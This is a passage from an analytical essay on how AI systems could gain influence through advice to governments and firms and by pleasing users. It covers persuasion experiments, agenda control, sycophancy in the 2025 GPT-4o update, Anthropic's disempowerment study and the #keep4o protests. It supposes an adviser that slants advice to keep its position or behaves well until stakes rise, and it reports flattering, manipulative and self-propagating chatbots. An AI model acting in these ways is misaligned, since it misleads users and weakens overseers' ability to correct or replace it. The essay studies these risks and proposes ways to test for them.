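Firms could also rehearse a withdrawal by working without the system for a day. They would lose some output and make some mistakes, but they would learn how hard it would be to stop using the system, and their staff would get some practice. Occasional practice may not be enough, though. The Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without the software when their detection rate fell, so if the fall was real, that practice didn't prevent it.

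Many firms will find all this too expensive. Suppose that keeping two spare bookkeepers costs $200,000 a year and would reduce the cost of leaving by $2 million. Over five years the firm would spend $1 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of having to leave in that time is above 50%, ignoring interest and any better terms the firm could negotiate. A firm that thinks this unlikely would sensibly let the bookkeepers go. But if thousands of firms do the same and a government then needs to withdraw a dangerous system, almost nobody will be able to do the work without it.

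## Giving advice to governments and firms

An AI system that only gives advice doesn't control money or sign orders, so its influence depends on how often people follow its recommendations. People who were glad they took one recommendation ask for more, as Christiano expected, and gradually spend less time checking them.

Suppose a council official can check a recommendation for £50 of staff time, and missing a mistake would cost £2,000. Checking is worthwhile only while the official thinks the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. One simple way to estimate that chance after $n$ recommendations without a mistake is

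$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The estimated chance that the next recommendation is flawed falls below 2.5% after 39 sound ones. The official could then reasonably stop checking, but would learn much less from then on about whether the advice was still sound. If missing a mistake would cost £1 million, the official should, by the same rule, keep checking for about 20,000 recommendations, so people have good reason to go on checking large decisions. In practice, though, a large decision often depends on many small ones, such as which assumptions go into a spreadsheet.

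As AI advice improves, people may also lose the knowledge they need to check it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of people who make decisions by combining general knowledge, which their community shares, with knowledge of their own situation. In the model, accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Since individual learning builds the shared knowledge, that shrinks too. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can make people in the model better off, but when AI is very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its results depend on the model's assumptions.

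### Advice at the top of government

In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI for a second opinion. He asked questions such as "What have others done?" and whether to think the complete opposite (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, and said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. His spokesman said they put no sensitive information into the systems and asked only about general considerations.

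Kristersson still made the decisions, and asking for a second opinion is one of the safer ways to use an adviser because it implies that he already had a first. But "What have others done?" is a request for a list of options, and he might never find out if the list left out a country that had tried something different.

The Swedish prime minister's remarks about using ChatGPT caused a backlash. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, notes that OpenAI announced a rollout of ChatGPT across the US government the same week. A rollout to officials could matter more than one prime minister's habits, since officials prepare the papers that ministers read. A minister who has never used a chatbot may still be getting its advice under a civil servant's name. Company directors may be too, since they mostly rely on papers prepared by managers.

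Neither the Swedish interview nor the American announcement shows that an AI system changed a policy. An adviser can change a decision-maker's mind, write the text that the decision-maker adopts, or choose which options the decision-maker sees. Considering these separately makes it easier to judge whether an AI system could change a policy.

### Changing a decision-maker's mind

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far their opinions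 moved compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

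The AI seems to have won mostly by giving people more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that the partner had lied. An official who spent ten minutes checking each of the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would need more than six hours.

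It's unclear how well these results apply to ministers and directors. The participants were paid volunteers on a survey website, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among those who already knew more about the issue. The experiments didn't allow anyone to paste in text, whereas a civil servant can hand a minister a prepared brief. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, while officials who ask an assistant for advice usually don't ask it to argue for one side.

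The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. That is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about a minister who reads the advice and signs an order the same day. A minister might also consult the same system every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

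The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude by about 21p. So AI can persuade people to act on what it tells them, at least when the stakes are tiny.

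### Writing the text

An AI system can influence a law by drafting it, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a minister asks an AI system to write a law that cuts taxes for small businesses. The draft needs a definition of "small", and the system chooses "fewer than 50 employees". If no one feels strongly about the number, it becomes law. The minister gets the tax cut she asked for, but a firm with 60 employees loses out because of a choice that no person made. Even if her officials rewrite a tenth of the provisions, the rest stay as the system wrote them.

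Much of politics consists of producing text. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* argues that skill with language is probably what AI agents need to affect democracy, since legislation is written and candidates campaign with words.

Mistakes can get through in the same way. The OECD entry *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) reports that Ebba Busch used a quotation invented by ChatGPT in a major speech and attributed it to the journalist Elina Pahnke. (The entry's summary is itself AI-generated.) Pahnke was well placed to know she had never said it, but there may be nobody so well placed to object to an invented number in a technical annex.

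Drafting a law with an AI system at least leaves a record. Officials can keep the system's first version and compare it with the law that passes to see which of the system's choices remain.

### Choosing which options people see

Agenda control can work through the order of the votes alone, without hiding any option. Suppose three councillors are deciding whether to repair an old swimming pool (A), rebuild it (B) or close it (C).

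- The first councillor wants to keep the pool as cheaply as possible and ranks the options A, B, C.
- The second thinks repairs are a waste of money. She would rebuild the pool or else close it, so she ranks them B, C, A.
- The third wants to spend as little as possible and ranks them C, A, B.

All three rankings are sensible, but two of the three councillors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the council picks, a majority prefers another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the same rankings and credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering the paradox in 1785.

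If the council votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A, repair |
| A against C | C | C against B | B, rebuild |
| A against B | A | A against C | C, close |

Someone who wanted the pool repaired could therefore get their way by suggesting that the council first choose between rebuilding and closing it, which would sound neutral.

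The councillors might see through it. In the first row, the second councillor could work out that if B wins the first round, the council will end up with A, which she likes least. She would do better to vote for C in the first round, and C would then win both rounds. But even if all the councillors think ahead like this, each of the three orders leads to a different result, so whoever sets the order can still control the outcome by choosing a different order.

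However, the trick works only when the group's preferences go round in a circle. If each councillor ranked the three options at random, this would happen one time in 18. Otherwise, one option would beat each of the others, and it would win whatever the order of the votes, provided the councillors voted for what they preferred.

An adviser who writes the list of options, and can leave one out, can have more influence than one who argues openly for an option, since people who hear an argument at least know what to disagree with. Suppose all three members of a council would rather turn their pool over to a swimming club that has offered to run it, but the briefing doesn't mention the club. The council will vote to repair, rebuild or close the pool, and the vote will look normal.

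Research on human committees supports part of this. The economists Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a flying club that had to choose which aircraft to buy, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the members, who held strong and conflicting opinions, were to choose among hundreds of possible fleets by majority vote in a single meeting. The resulting research suggested that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision. But according to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the effect is clear only in experiments that severely restricted conversation among committee members. Councillors who talk among themselves might well think of something the agenda left out.

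People who control an agenda also seem to face little punishment for using it to their own advantage. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment in which a committee voted on a series of proposals and a chair chose their order. Chairs arranged the order to their own advantage, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. People might be similarly forgiving of an AI adviser that arranged their choices to its own advantage but was helpful in many other ways, and they might not notice what it was doing.

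### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, try to measure changes like these. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

The central idea is a decisive coalition, which is a set of members who get their way whenever they agree. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory (2021)* gives the standard definition. A coalition $C$ is decisive for option $x$ over option $y$ if, whatever everyone else prefers,

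$$C \subseteq N^{xy} \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y$$

Here $N^{xy}$ is the set of members who prefer $x$ to $y$, and $x \succ y$ means that the group ranks $x$ above $y$. Under majority voting, any two of the three councillors are decisive. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They describe three ways AI could reduce people's power: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in the decision; AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own; and agenda control.

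A committee that decides by majority shows how the first two would appear in the figures.

| Committee | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of them | With no AI | With only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three officials | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three officials, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two officials, three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

If a five-member committee decides by majority, cutting two officials lets two people decide for everyone. If AI systems take those two seats instead, the remaining officials can make a decision without an AI system's vote only if all three agree. Once an AI system replaces a third official, the AI systems can make decisions without any official's vote. AI systems could also gain this power without formally having a vote. If two of five officials approve everything a system recommends, it effectively has their votes.

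In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This resembles a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a group always ranks three or more options consistently, whatever its members prefer, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how its members rank those two. Arrow's proof implies that the overlap between any two decisive coalitions must also be decisive, so in a finite group one member decides everything. Majority voting avoids this because two pairs of councillors can share a member who isn't decisive alone, but as a result it sometimes produces circular rankings, as it did over the swimming pool.

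Arrow's theorem applies just as well to a group of people, so it doesn't predict that AI will end up in charge. A company whose founder makes every decision has reached the model's end state without any AI. To tell whether people have lost control to AI, an observer needs to know who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

Agenda control is harder to measure. In the example of the missing swimming club, every decisive coalition was made up only of councillors, so a table of who votes would not reveal the problem. An auditor would have to treat the selection of options as part of the decision and ask who could have added an option.

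In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

Override rates would be useful but hard to interpret. If officials rejected 10% of recommendations last year and 2% this year, the advice may have improved, or they may have stopped reading it carefully. A ministry could find out by mixing a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones. It would cancel any that officials approved before they took effect. The lower override rate would be good news if officials caught 19 out of 20 bad recommendations, but not if they caught only four.

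### Slant

An AI adviser can consistently favour certain policies without pursuing any goal. It might recommend solutions that come up often in its training text, or that the people who rated its answers liked. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with general-purpose chatbots shifted people's political views, including some chatbots that nobody had told to persuade.

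A slant like this matters more in a widely used model than in a human consultant. If 500 councils each hire a different consultant, and each consultant pushes spending up or down by 5% at random, the average push across all the councils would typically be around 0.2%, because most of the errors cancel out. If the councils all use one model that pushes spending up by 5%, the average push is 5%. The model has more influence than any of the consultants, even if it has no aims for council spending.

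Testing for a slant is fairly simple. A researcher could ask a model to pick the better bid in each of a hundred pairs of bids for public contracts, then swap the bidders' names and ask again. If the model kept favouring the same company after the swap, something other than the quality of the bids would be affecting its recommendations. But the test wouldn't show why. The company might have had good press in the training data, or the developer might have made the model favour it.

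If an AI system is using its advice to seek influence, any bias in that advice should depend on what the system stands to gain. Suppose a health ministry asks its AI adviser whether to store patient records in a common format that any AI system can read, or in one that works best with the current adviser. An influence-seeking adviser would have a reason to recommend the second. If the ministry then says it will replace the adviser next month whichever format it chooses, an adviser that wanted only to keep its position would no longer have that reason, but a bias learned from marketing material would probably persist.

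This comparison could also be misleading. The adviser might not believe what the ministry tells it, or might want to help a successor with the same aims. It could give truthful advice on every question researchers thought to test, and wait to give misleading advice until the stakes were higher.

### When advisers compete

One reply to these worries is that officials don't have to rely on a single adviser. Ministers have always heard from civil servants, lobbyists and academics who disagree, and they can compare several AI systems just as easily. A rival system can point out a false claim that the official would have missed, and it has good reason to do so if it is competing for the work.

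Comparing the advice of several advisers is especially good for finding options that one of them left out, because only one adviser has to mention an option. If three advisers each leave out the best option 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three will leave it out only one time in a thousand.

Three advisers from different companies may run on the same model. If each adviser leaves out the best option one time in ten, three independent advisers would all miss it only one time in a thousand, but three that share all their blind spots would all miss it one time in ten. Even if only half of each adviser's omissions come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss the option about one time in twenty, so adding the second and third advisers only halves the risk. An official who doesn't know that the advisers share a model may also become more confident when they agree. Officials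 would therefore do better to ask which model each adviser uses than to count the advisers. Models from different developers may also share blind spots if they learned from much the same text, so a person who knows the subject is still a valuable addition.

Competition also doesn't limit the power of the companies that make the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a debate can use the best persuasive AI, its developers can still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But they also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. That could give officials a wider range of advice than they get now, provided the models behind it are reasonably varied.

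### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The levels would depend on how much legitimacy each area needs and how easily people could reverse a decision. They also want organisations to test their ability to restore human decision-making and to keep the expertise needed to do so.

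A law requiring every decisive coalition to include at least one person would stop AI systems from pushing a decision through against the wishes of every human member. But the AI systems would need only one official's agreement, and the officials might still be unable to decide anything without an AI system's support. In the committee of two officials and three AI systems, for example, the law would block the all-AI coalition but give the officials no way to act by themselves. A better rule would also guarantee that people could make a decision when all the AI systems opposed it. Otherwise, people might be unable to vote to remove the systems.

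Requiring people to be present also doesn't ensure that they think. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The official could make better use of some of that time by reviewing fewer decisions, with the right to see which options the system rejected. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A committee could do the same by agreeing on a list of options before it opened the AI's briefing, which would take little effort and reduce the system's control over the agenda.

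Human participation would be hardest to preserve in a fast-moving conflict. *AI as Strategist* describes experiments in which a few AI models made strategy. The experiments suggested that AI agents could in future trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the danger of escalation can be drawn towards conflict. The evidence comes from a small number of scenarios, and the paper describes it as anecdotal. But a government in such a conflict would have to choose between giving its officers time to consider each move, which might let the enemy get ahead, and letting them approve moves they hadn't had time to understand.

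## Pleasing users

Christiano's third way for AI systems to gain influence was making people happy. This would probably work best when someone asks a chatbot about something personal, such as a quarrel with his sister. Unlike a minister, whose officials might catch bad advice, he usually has nobody to check the answer, and he may judge it mainly by how it makes him feel.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic system could gain a lot of influence without seeking any, mostly because users would choose to rely on it and its developer would choose to deploy it more widely.

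### From a thumbs-up to a habit

Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding after an argument and asks a chatbot whether he was right. It could tell him that he was protecting himself, or that his sister was probably hurt and he should ring her. He prefers the first answer and gives it a thumbs-up. Ratings like his help train a preference model, and training then shifts the chatbot towards answers that the model scores highly.

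A slight preference among users can become a strong habit in the system. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer over the candid one 55% of the time. Training doesn't try to match that figure. It tries to raise the score, and the agreeable answer has the higher score every time. Developers usually hold the system back with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. In a common form of this penalty, if the agreeable answer scores $d$ more than the candid one and the penalty has weight $\beta$, training that runs to completion multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

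$$e^{d/\beta}$$

A 55% preference corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one about 88% of the time. In practice, developers combine several scores, and a score for accuracy could cancel such a small advantage.

The company then tries the new version on a few users and looks at their ratings and how much they use it. If they like it, the company releases it to everyone. The man comes back with a question about his job, and a year later he asks the chatbot before he answers any difficult message. By then more of his life depends on what the chatbot tells him. If the company announced that it was withdrawing the chatbot, he might cancel his subscription or join a protest, which would make it harder for the company to go ahead.

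The chatbot needn't have planned any of this, and it may not even remember him from one conversation to the next.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case of this process going wrong. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company reported that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

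OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of the company's first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

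Users' approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's checks before release. Most of the automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began correcting the mistake late on Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the flattery reached many people even in a few days.

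Flattery this crude provoked a public backlash, so it would have been a foolish strategy for a system seeking influence. Milder flattery is harder to notice. If a model agreed with its users only slightly more often than it should, each answer might look reasonable, and users would probably still like the model.

### How flattery affects judgement

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether they do. The question affects many people, since 30% of teenagers in a survey the paper cites reported talking to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations.

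The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models told these writers that they weren't at fault. The GPT-4o version they tested predated the April update, so this milder sycophancy already existed before it.

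In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. The table compares people who talked to the flattering version with those who talked to the critical one.

| What people reported afterwards | Difference with the flattering version |
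|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of asking it similar questions again | 13% higher |

People didn't seem to notice the flattery, since both groups described the AI as objective or fair about equally often. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologise.

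These results probably overstate how much a developer would lose by making its model more honest. The critical version was told to find the user's conduct unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it wasn't neutral. An assistant that considered the whole story and then gave a balanced answer might be nearly as popular as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would come back, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they did.

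Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper includes three experiments with 2,405 people. In the preprint, the human answers to general questions came from advice columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than the user's friends would be.

Flattery is probably less rewarding in work where mistakes soon become obvious. An assistant that praises a broken program will lose its user's trust when the program crashes. The man who skipped the wedding may never get such clear evidence that the chatbot was wrong, especially if he takes its advice and doesn't ring his sister.

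### What people ask for

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, researchers didn't read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each of three kinds of distortion.

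The researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They separately looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
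|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | The user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column's figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate because the column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, while mild cases occurred in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

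Conversations with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality are rare, but *Who's in Charge?* estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it scripted users' entire courtships, including how many hours to wait before replying.

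Users usually asked Claude whether they were wrong or what to say, and mostly accepted the answer. Anthropic concludes that they were giving up their own judgement voluntarily and that Claude was going along with it. An AI system gains influence without having to persuade anyone when people ask it to make their decisions.

Some of this deference is reasonable, such as when a tired parent lets Claude decide what to cook. People follow doctors' advice without checking it, and *Who's in Charge?* accepts that someone who navigates by GPS has lost nothing important by being unable to steer by the stars. The study counts deference as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

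It is harder to judge a case where a user asks whether to leave her husband and Claude confidently says yes. She might have wanted a frank second opinion. A transcript rarely shows whether the answer fitted her values, so the researchers could measure the potential for harm much more easily than actual harm.

### Ratings and regret

*Who's in Charge?* also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

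Approval fell well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, often because they regretted what they had done. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept giving higher ratings than average. This is a serious weakness in ratings as a training signal, because people who don't realise they were misled have no reason to give a low rating.

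The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, they would have become more common among the selected answers as the number to choose from grew. Their frequency changed little in either direction.

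This suggests that a developer can keep users' preference for such answers from passing directly into training. Anthropic had trained the preference model in the test to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But the model didn't correct the problem, and training with it would have done little to stop a system that already gave disempowering answers. The test also counted many direct answers as disempowering when users had asked Claude for a value judgement, and some of those users may have been right to want one.

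Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10% of these conversations. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models alone to explain. People also talked more about the riskiest topics, but the rate rose within those topics too.

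The people who give ratings may have changed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about answers that didn't work. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.5%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. People may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations.

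### Users who defended GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions.

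OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. By 12 August, it was available again to all paying users by default, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it, according to Willison (2025). Altman said that people's attachment to particular models felt different from their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and stronger. He also called the sudden removal of models that people depended on a mistake, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

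Affection was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found signs of an emotional bond in 402 (27%). Other people had spent a long time building their work around how GPT-4o behaved, or thought that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. People who post under such a hashtag are the ones who care most, so their posts are weak evidence of how ordinary users felt.

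Users who chose the restored GPT-4o could still be switched to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this in September 2025, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called the model that users were defending "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon.

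On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. People protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. The model stayed available to software developers in some form, though Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT.

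The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. GPT-4o thus influenced its developer's decision, though there is no sign that it sought to. OpenAI ended its commitment to the model by waiting until few people used it and making its successors more appealing to those who did.

We can't tell from this case how a company would act if it needed to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons. The removal in August was part of a product launch, so OpenAI could reverse it fairly easily. The sycophantic update in April did have safety problems, and OpenAI withdrew it despite its good ratings. But people had used it for only a few days, so it was an easy case, like the suspension of Fable 5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who saw the attachment to GPT-4o as a safety concern in itself, since people may fight to keep a model that is good at responding to their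 emotions.

Some of GPT-4o's manner may have outlasted it. OpenAI says feedback from people who wanted the model back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities. In this way, a habit that users love can survive after the company retires the models that first had it. The habit might be harmless, such as a friendly tone, or it might be a readiness to agree.

### Companions

Companionship apps such as Replika let people build a relationship with a chatbot over months or years, and some Replika users say it does them good. Wu describes a study in which Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users, who found the relationship rewarding and valued a companion that accepted them without judging. Banks found that when a similar service, Soulmate AI, shut down, some users saw it as the loss of a piece of software and others as something like a death.

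These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but people who have stayed with an app are likely to think well of it. *Who's in Charge?* cites two trials, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, that randomly assigned people to different kinds of sustained interaction with AI. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to mental or social health. People could still reasonably enjoy a companion that doesn't improve their health, as they enjoy novels and television.

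Zhang and colleagues, whose work is also cited in *Who's in Charge?*, identified six kinds of harmful behaviour in Replika conversations that users had shared on Reddit. People are more likely to share strange conversations than dull ones, so the collection can show that such behaviour exists but not how common it is.

A companion chatbot can also keep people using it without pleasing them. Suppose a woman types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, or that it was about to tell her a secret. She stays for another ten minutes out of guilt or curiosity. Training will reinforce such replies if the developer scores the chatbot on minutes of use, but they might count against it if the score depends on whether she is glad a month later that she has the app. In both cases, the chatbot has the same influence over her evening, and the developer has the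 same power to choose the score.

People can become attached to ordinary assistants as well. According to *Who's in Charge?*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that several members of an online community of people with AI partners had first used the AI for practical tasks. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss these users.

### Characters that users copy

*Who's in Charge?* found that in some conversations showing severe attachment to Claude, users had given the AI a name and an anniversary date. Some kept "memory files" to bring the same character back in a new conversation, since it would otherwise have disappeared when the chat ended.

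People on internet forums have described chatbots taking on a distinct personality during a long conversation and encouraging the user to post the chatbot's words online or paste them into other chatbots, where a similar character then appears. These reports are anecdotes, not established findings. They can't show how common the behaviour is, and it's often unclear whether the chatbot or the user suggested it.

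This could happen without a plan, because the characters that stay in circulation are the ones somebody wants to save or share. Chain letters spread the same way. If each person who adopts a character passes it on to an average of 1.2 others, ten users will lead to about 62 new ones in the tenth round of copying, but only about one if the average is 0.8.

A developer could therefore stop the spread without preventing every case, by making the characters a little less appealing or a little harder to recreate. It would also be useful to know whether a character still asks for copies when its user shows no interest in making any, because that would mean the model is doing more than agreeing with the user.

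### Whether sycophancy has fallen

After the failed update, OpenAI said it would test new models for sycophancy and could block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model. As Wu notes, it later reported that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, though its summary of the Claude study gives no figures.

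Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025 and still found widespread sycophancy. But they tested a mixture of old and new models from several companies, so their results can't show whether sycophancy was falling. The rise in worrying conversations with Claude doesn't settle the question either, because sycophancy can fall while its effects grow. If the share of personal conversations in which a model flatters people falls by a quarter, but people have twice as many of these conversations, the model will flatter them 50% more often.

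Much of this evidence comes from AI companies, which hold the conversation records and also sell the products. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers have had to rely on what these companies publish or on public collections of conversations that may not be typical. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude.

Outsiders can test for sycophancy without such data. They could describe the missed wedding to a model from the brother's side, then give the same facts from the sister's. A model that tells both siblings they were right is flattering at least one of them. Researchers could repeat the test with hundreds of disputes whenever a company released a new model, and publish the results.

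Developers may also be able to reduce flattery without making their models cold. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had the AI give the same verdict in either a friendly or a more machine-like tone. How right people thought they were depended on whether the AI had agreed with them, and the friendly tone made no clear difference.

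## Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims

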